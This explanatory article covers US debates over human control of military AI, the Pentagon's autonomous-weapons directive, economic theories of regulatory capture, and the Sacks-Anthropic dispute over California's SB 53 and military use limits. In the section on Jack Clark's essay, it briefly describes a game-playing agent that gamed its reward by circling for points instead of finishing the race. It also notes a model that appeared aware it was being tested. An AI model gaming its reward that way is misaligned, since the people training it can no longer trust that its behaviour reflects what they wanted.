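# Human oversight of military AI and the charge of regulatory capture in the United States

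## What human oversight of weapons and regulatory capture mean

Human oversight of military AI is any arrangement by which people decide, supervise or can stop what a military AI system does. In early 2026 it was openly disputed in the United States between the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies for most military work but would not allow Claude to be used in lethal autonomous warfare or in mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic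 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The Pentagon objects that a supplier must not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Other critics question the company's motives. They say AI developers issue safety warnings to obtain regulation that favours them over competitors, a form of what economists and political scientists call regulatory capture.

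### Degrees of human control

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. For example, suppose an armed drone flying over a road finds five vehicles. Its software labels three of them as tanks, one as a fuel lorry and one as an ambulance, but the third "tank" is a farm tractor.

With a human in the loop, the drone shows its findings to an operator, who must approve each attack. The operator has to look at each target but may still miss that the third tank is a tractor. With a human on the loop, the drone picks a vehicle and begins its attack while a supervisor watches and can call it off. If it heads for the tractor, the supervisor has until impact to notice, and someone watching forty drones at once probably will not. With the human out of the loop, a commander decides beforehand to launch the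 drone against tanks in a certain area, and the drone selects and attacks them on its own. This is a fully autonomous weapon, and people make all their decisions about the attack before any person or camera has seen the tractor.

Which of these arrangements a weapon falls under depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defence company. They can carry out a whole mission unaided, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s. A limit on autonomous weapons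 is therefore largely a limit on how armed forces use machines they may already own.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader to argue why a person should be kept in decisions to use weapons. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

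The story is mixed evidence for human oversight, since a human was in the loop and the error still went through. Ramos grants that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, and that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean. Ramos's argument concerns close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to infer intent, such as whether a figure in a window is hanging laundry or raising a rifle. Ramos believes a machine that compares pixels with learned patterns cannot do this, however much data it has. Anthropic's stated reason is different. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but today's models are too unreliable to run them. Better test results could one day resolve Amodei's objection, but not Ramos's.

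### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already contained the phrase that most later argument is about, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In January 2023 the Pentagon issued a new version, the first major update in a decade. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original directive, reviewed the new version in *Noteworthy* (2023). An official quoted in a Department of Defense news item played down the revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

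The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This covers drones that nobody is watching as well as drones with a supervisor who can stop an attack but need not approve it. The Congressional Research Service reserves "full autonomy" for drones that nobody is watching. People in this dispute can therefore use the same words to mean different weapons.

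A semi-autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This is usually described as "human in the loop", but the operator does not have to approve each strike. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks and let the drone choose among them. Choosing tanks in general, or one model of tank, does not count as selecting a group. Just Security raises a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The question is whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask for new instructions. That rule helps with a tank that has left the area, but not with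 one that is still inside it and may not have belonged to the original formation.

The central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who order or carry out an attack must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. No one has to approve each target, so even a drone that nobody is watching could comply. The Congressional Research Service explains that a human can meet the standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

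The directive does not say how much judgment is appropriate. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right amount depends on the setting. That makes some sense, since a ship's gun facing a volley of missiles has seconds, while a drone over a country road may have minutes. But the vagueness also leaves outsiders no way to tell whether a given weapon complies. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity carried over from 2012, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again left the phrase unexplained.

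The directive restricts new autonomous weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to approve them at two stages. Three officials must approve a weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, they must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first stage, the reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions and that lawyers have completed their review. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms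 or the intended targets, the weapon must be reviewed again.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles; and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. So the drone over the road needs no senior approval if an operator selects its targets. If it selects them itself, it needs approval twice, whether or not someone supervises it, and after that the armed forces may use it. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. The text supports only the weaker claim that nobody may develop or field one without those approvals or a waiver.

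The directive is also narrow. It binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, falls outside it, as do police and border agencies. The directive applies only to weapons, so a model that analyses intelligence or drafts plans may fall outside it even if its output influences the choice of targets. It does not cover surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other limit. Because it is departmental policy rather than law, the Pentagon can change it, though Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days. In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

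### Regulatory capture

The charge that safety warnings serve commercial ends draws on theories of why governments regulate. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things that industries want from the state, which has a power to coerce that no firm has: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices. Subsidies attract newcomers who share them, whereas control over entry keeps newcomers out. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Firms can win such favours even when the public loses more than they gain, because each voter loses too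 little to study the matter and each firm has a great deal at stake.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found that states with longer average rail hauls, where trucks competed less with trains, allowed heavier trucks. This pattern is consistent with railroad influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another explanation. States with long hauls may be thinly populated, so a heavy truck endangers fewer people there, and a regulator who cared only for the public might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that the deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years later was hard to reconcile with a theory in which industry keeps its barriers.

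Regulation can favour small firms as well as large ones. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, Stigler noted, the smallest refiners received 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The usual argument is that safety rules favour large firms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that large companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and that the bank rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman allows that such rules may still do more good than harm.

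Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures shut down their competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the two groups disagree over details. Baptists might back a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want fewer sellers and just as many drinkers.

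Yandle's best case is the Clean Air Act of 1977, under which every new coal-fired power plant had to install expensive scrubbers, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because their western competitors lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal. A limit on sulphur emissions would have served clean air without favouring the eastern producers, so the choice to require scrubbers reveals the commercial interest. The theory's weakness is that it fits nearly every rule. Yandle writes that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", so finding them behind a particular rule is poor evidence against it.

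A more exact account of how a firm profits from a burden comes from Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They consider a market with one dominant firm and many small ones, and a measure, such as a compulsory product standard, that raises everybody's costs. The small firms cut their output, the price goes up, and the dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Holding its output fixed, the condition is

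ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) εₛ)) > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, ΔAC the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, σ the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ the responsiveness of consumer demand and of the small firms' supply to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1. The left side is then half of ΔMC. A standard that adds $10 a unit to the small firms' costs raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm comes out ahead if complying costs it less than $5 a unit. It can profit from a rule that also costs it money.

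Salop and Scheffman treat profit to the dominant firm, harm to its rivals and harm to consumers as separate conditions, and the first does not guarantee the other two. If a standard improves a product enough that people want more of it, consumers may gain even at a higher price.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to technology companies, arguing that firms which call for regulation often shape it, entrench themselves and "convert public fears into private moats". It considers the sector especially prone to this because innovation is rapid and officials depend on industry for information. Whether a particular request fits this pattern depends on the evidence, and the most demanding standard is that of Carpenter and Moss in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They speak of capture only where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away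 from the public interest and towards its own. Under their standard, anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A company's gain from a rule establishes none of the three. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so someone always gains. The gain may be a by-product of a rule that officials wanted for other reasons, or the public may gain as well. Motive proves little more, since nearly every firm has one. Carpenter and Moss describe an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would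 come to share the railroads' views. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

The first step, defining the public interest, is the difficult one for military AI. Engstrom (2013) makes the general point that nobody can say policy has strayed from the public interest without first defining it. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed. But as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Anyone who alleges capture in this field therefore has to supply a benchmark, and the obvious candidates (fewer mistaken attacks, a more effective military, privacy for citizens) can conflict.

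### Four tests

Four questions follow from this literature, and they apply to companies that resist safety rules as much as to those that ask for them.

1. Does the company seek a rule that binds its rivals, or only a term in its own contract? Stigler's industries want the state's power to coerce. A firm that refuses certain work under its own contract coerces no competitor, and its rivals are free to take the business. One company can do both at once, asking a legislature for a law and a customer for a clause, so each request needs its own answer. A clause can also turn into a rule if an agency copies it into everybody's contracts.

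2. Does the company gain relative to its rivals? Salop and Scheffman's condition compares the two sets of costs. A developer that already runs extensive safety tests would pay little extra under a law that made them compulsory, while a newcomer might pay a great deal. Lost contracts count on the other side, though not conclusively: a company may have gambled on a reputation for caution and misjudged its customer, or may be winning elsewhere what it loses at the Pentagon.

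3. Does the agency do what the company wants, at the public's cost? Both halves matter. An agency that punishes a company is hard to describe as its captive, and one that grants a request may have done so because the request was sound. Carpenter and Moss add that capture can work by loosening rules, which they call corrosive capture. Firms that profit when an agency drops a safeguard therefore face the same question as firms that profit when it adopts one.

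4. Do parties with no commercial stake ask for the same rule? Human Rights Watch was criticising the Pentagon's vagueness in 2023, two years before Anthropic won its Pentagon contract, and Just Security notes that a United Nations policy paper of the same year sought a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons by 2026. This is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the worry. It is weak evidence about why a company shares it, since in Yandle's theory the bootlegger needs the Baptist to be sincere. The details need comparing too: a treaty that forbids such weapons to every state is a different rule from a contract term that rests on the present unreliability of one company's model, and support for the treaty does not automatically carry over to the contract.

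## David Sacks's charge against Anthropic, October 2025

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. His complaint was about state AI laws, which he thought harmed startups. It did not concern weapons. At the time, Anthropic was supplying the Pentagon under a two-year, $200 million agreement dating from that July.

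### The essay and the post

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had published the text of a conference talk, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), the day before. In it, Clark recalls seeing shapes in a dark bedroom as a child, turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and he described himself as "deeply afraid".

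Some of his reasons were technical. Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to train their successors. Clark also described a 2016 experiment in which he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program never finished the race because it learned to drive in circles, setting itself on fire, to hit the same high-score barrel repeatedly. Clark thinks a language model trained to be "helpful" presents the same problem, because the reward only roughly matches what people want. He added that none of these concerns depends on whether the models are self-aware.

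Clark's policy proposals were mild. He wanted companies to spend more time listening to people outside the field. He also wanted people worried about jobs to demand economic data, and the public to demand monitoring of users' mental health and details about misaligned systems. He did not propose a licence or any limit on who may build a model, and he did not discuss weapons policy. A suspicious reader could, however, point to his remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He wanted a transparency regime in place before the crisis came.

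Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A week later, he said the real issue was an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, similarly accused AI safety groups in general of using their influence in one state to make law for the whole country.

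Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and would have preferred one federal standard, but had backed a California law because Congress was slow, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared the law's requirements to labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry.

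Amodei answered at greater length on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the California law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

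The second point holds only for startups that are Anthropic's customers, such as one that builds a legal-research tool on Claude. A startup that trains its own model to compete with Claude is a rival. If regulation kept such rivals out, the legal-research company would have fewer suppliers to choose from, and Anthropic could charge it more.

### The case for the charge

The theory behind Sacks's posts is respectable. Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a law required every developer of AI models to spend $5 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports, Anthropic would spend about 0.07 per cent of its revenue, which was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. A startup with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 per cent. Some startups would close and others would never open.

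Voters and legislators who are frightened by warnings about AI ask for rules. Few legislators know how to test a model, so they turn to the companies that do, and those companies recommend the tests they already run. None of this requires anyone to lie. Clark may be as frightened as he says, and Anthropic may still profit. Sacks also alleged intent when he used the word "strategy". His post offered no evidence of intent, but the worry about startups does not depend on it.

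In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects, but a licence is still control over entry in Stigler's sense, since a newcomer may not start without permission. Someone who remembered that hearing also had reason to be wary when another leading developer spoke of danger and regulation together.

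The kind of rule Anthropic was asking for in 2025 therefore matters. A law that requires companies to publish information costs them money but keeps nobody out of the market, whereas a licensing requirement can keep companies out even if the licence is free.

### California's SB 53

The law behind the quarrel was Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed on 8 September and Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported it. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". The previous year, Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

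The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts developers by whether they have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and by whether they and their affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The vetoed bill used the same computing threshold and paired it with a training cost of over $100 million.

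| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| A model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, a way to get in touch); report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
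| A model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue over $500 million | All of the above; publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it; summarise risk assessments for each new model; regularly send the state summaries of risks from models in internal use |

Amodei's statement that the law exempts every company below $500 million is therefore a little too strong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, shows that a smaller company with a very large model still has duties, though they are light. A competent employee could write the short report in an afternoon. Startups that adapt other people's models face some uncertainty, because the count of operations includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A small company that fine-tunes a huge open model might have to argue about whether it had "trained"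 one. If it lost, it would move into the middle row of the table.

The claim of harm to startups does not hold for SB 53. The startup with $20 million in revenue, which would have lost a quarter of its income under the imaginary law, pays nothing under SB 53 unless it trains a model on a scale that few startups can afford.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that SB 53 let small developers off. They wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with a powerful model. Their approach would have made the bill harder on startups, and Anthropic had argued for the opposite.

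The allegation that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is also weak. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, eight months before Anthropic endorsed it. By then the state senate had passed it by 37 votes to none. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and its registered supporters included the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy, none of which sells AI models. Anthropic had some influence on the text, since Amodei takes credit for an early form of the exemption, but that influence favoured startups.

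Anthropic had also opposed a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Sacks might reply that without that opposition there would have been no "frenzy". But the US Senate struck out the measure by 99 votes to 1, which is hard to attribute to one company's lobbying.

Part of Sacks's complaint still holds. He warned that state laws would become a patchwork, and by September 2025 there were signs of one. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, which gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's gave them 15 days. New York's bill also set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence, compared with California's $1 million. A company operating in both states would need two procedures. Anthropic says it dislikes patchworks too, but it was willing to accept one while it waited for Congress.

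### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic did stand to benefit from SB 53, though not at the expense of startups. Its endorsement said the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic already published a safety policy and long reports on its models, so the additional cost was small. It also wrote that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. That could hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public, since a large rival that spent less on testing could release its model a month sooner and take Anthropic's customers. A law that requires both companies to disclose reduces that advantage.

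This is a weak form of Salop and Scheffman's mechanism. The rivals whose costs it raises are other big developers, and the sums are small compared with the cost of training a model. Consumers may also benefit, because they learn things about the models that some companies would have preferred not to disclose. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires policy to move away from the public interest, and it is hard to see where SB 53 does that.

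The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions would have required independent audits from 2030, set fines of up to $10 million and covered developers with revenue above $100 million. The committee's staff attribute the changes to "opposition concerns", and Anthropic was a supporter. If industry pressure made the law serve the public interest less well, that pressure more likely came from the companies and associations that wanted a weaker law. However, Anthropic endorsed the bill only after it was weakened, and it had criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" in an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

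After his veto, Newsom commissioned the report that led to SB 53 from a working group. One of the group's three leaders was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as chief global affairs officer. Moves like this from public service to industry are often cited as evidence of capture. This one is weak evidence, because the working group advised against thresholds based on the developer's size, which were the feature of the law Anthropic was proudest of.

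A better argument for Sacks concerns what may happen after SB 53, which Anthropic wanted to be a start. Anthropic asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators with the power to update the rules, and it worried that the 10²⁶ threshold would miss some powerful models. The legislature wrote into the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Because computing gets cheaper, a threshold that spares nearly every startup in 2025 may catch many of them in 2030. Sacks will have been wrong about Anthropic if it then lobbies to keep small companies exempt, but his charge will look much better than it did in 2025 if Anthropic lets the exemption lapse or asks the government to require approval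 before models are released.

The people making and answering the charge had interests of their own. Sacks came from venture capital, which profits from startups, so he had a general reason to dislike rules that might burden them. This does not show that SB 53 threatened any company he had invested in. Elon Musk, who publicly agreed with Sacks, ran xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic's most prominent defender was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democrats, who called it "one of the good guys". He disclosed that Greylock, where he is a partner, has invested in Anthropic. These details come from *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). In the article, Sacks also denies that he was targeting Anthropic and notes that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

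404 Media thought many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that talk like Clark's is self-serving because it makes the companies sound powerful. It found the argument unconvincing from Sacks and Musk because, in its view, working for the president gave them a more direct way to shape regulation in their own favour. That is a fair criticism of the two men, but it doesn't address the argument about fixed costs.

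### The charge in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a new model, Claude Mythos, to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities and could be used to attack power grids and hospitals. It gave access to about 40 chosen companies, including Amazon, Google, Apple and Nvidia. Small (2026) reported that Sacks and other critics again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and that critics also dismissed the warning as marketing.

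Regulatory capture and marketing through fear are separate accusations that need different evidence. A company can frighten people into buying its product without help from the state. Capture requires a rule, and Anthropic's decision about its own model bound nobody else. Anyone who calls the warning marketing also has to explain why a company would advertise a product by refusing to sell it to most of its customers. It's possible to explain this, since the 40 companies with access were rich and scarcity can raise a price, but whether the warning was honest depends mainly on whether the model could do what Anthropic said.

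The argument resumed in August, when Anthropic was preparing to go public and its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. The hypothetical $5 million law would cost it less than a hundredth of one per cent of that revenue. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange, which began on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not denied it. Baker's account is hearsay and therefore weak evidence of what Amodei expects.

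Sacks called the vision "hubristic" and repeated his charge. He now said that Anthropic used fear to win strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would hurt startups and open-source models.

Amodei answered the podcast in a long post on X. He wrote that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting developers below some level of revenue or training cost, or models behind the frontier. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. He also said he wanted rules that left room for open models.

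Judging by SB 53, Amodei's description of his company's proposals is roughly accurate. But Sacks responded to the post by criticising a different idea, an agency to oversee AI, against which his charge is stronger. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences, and wrote that models would wait for testing and approval while China went ahead without such constraints. Such an agency could delay a newcomer for months while its money ran out, but SB 53 doesn't create one.

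Kahn takes Amodei's side with an analogy. San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops, and the big chains surely find the rules easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison somewhat understates the burden regulation can place on small firms, because a health inspection is cheap and a restaurant can open with a modest loan. Approving AI models might be more like approving medicines, Peltzman's example of a rule that favours large firms.

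In September, Sacks said that product liability should discipline AI companies, in place of an approval regime (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This helps his argument because it offers another way to reach the same end, much as a limit on sulphur emissions was an alternative to compulsory scrubbers. If liability would protect the public equally well without making companies wait for approval, a company that insists on approval should explain why. But liability applies only after the harm. SB 53 covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A startup with $20 million in revenue could not pay for such an event, and the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the damage would bankrupt the company that caused it.

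### The slowdown and the antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI developers to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Musk had endorsed Sacks's charge against Anthropic eleven months earlier.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all such subscribers. Huamani (2026) sets out their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that an agreement among the chief rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition gives customers less for their money and breaks antitrust law. Their lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private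 agreements control its safety.

The plaintiffs allege something close to a cartel, which is an agreement between companies, rather than regulatory capture, which works through the government. They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

Amodei had asked the government for an exemption, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought the companies could begin without one. A waiver would place no burden on Anthropic and would give it legal protection to discuss the pace of development with its largest competitors. Of Anthropic's requests to the government, this comes closest to the favours on Stigler's list, since firms that agree to hold back together can protect their profits much as firms that fix prices do. The waiver could also be necessary for safety. If each company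 would slow down only if the others did, they would have to talk to each other. Much would depend on how narrow the waiver was and whether outsiders could see what the companies said under it.

The government showed no sign of granting it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". According to Sacks's theory, they expect to profit from the rules. But Trump and Sacks, his former adviser, could hardly both be right about the same rules, because strict regulation that ruined the leading companies would not also entrench them.

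Some supporters of regulation also distrusted the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but also argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On that view, the danger of capture is a reason for officials to write the rules themselves, a very different conclusion from Sacks's.

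### Capture and limits on military use

Sacks's charge is hard to apply to the Pentagon because it centres on SB 53, a law with almost no bearing on military AI. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder if a person did it. That could describe a fully autonomous weapon, but the definition excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government".

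Anthropic's restrictions on government customers were already causing friction in October 2025. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* mentioned, separately from Sacks's post, a Semafor report that the company had refused requests from federal law enforcement to use its AI for purposes including domestic surveillance. Such a refusal puts no burden on a startup and may even bring it a customer.

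When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, accused Amodei of seeking power, which is a different charge from Sacks's. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*, Michael says that Amodei "wants nothing more than to try to personally control the US Military". Like the Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto, this accusation would still apply even if the limits lost Anthropic money and only helped its competitors.

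## The negotiation over Anthropic's two limits and "any lawful use"

In the last days of a contract dispute that had begun in autumn 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military. During the talks Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept the two limits. Its lawsuits later made public three months of emails between Michael and Amodei. The fullest account of the talks is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, but her account rests largely on facts that the government did not dispute.

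### Claude in military use before the dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces, according to Lin's earlier ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that can analyse Top Secret documents. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July.

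Anthropic was a willing military supplier. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The documents show that OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements of the same size that month. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility" or military decision-making, for purposes ranging from warfighting to logistics.

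The Pentagon had no recorded complaint about Anthropic's terms at this stage. Its security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force, though this doesn't show that anyone senior had read them. Michael says he read the contracts only after he took charge of AI at the Pentagon, and found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using Claude for battlefield management and for defence against missile attack. He said this on a podcast that *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes at length. Lin's order partly supports his account, since Anthropic could not have agreed to drop "most restrictions" if there had only ever been two. Michael also blamed the Biden administration for the restrictions, but the $200 million agreement dates from Trump's second term.

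### What the two limits covered

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. The company objected to weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets.

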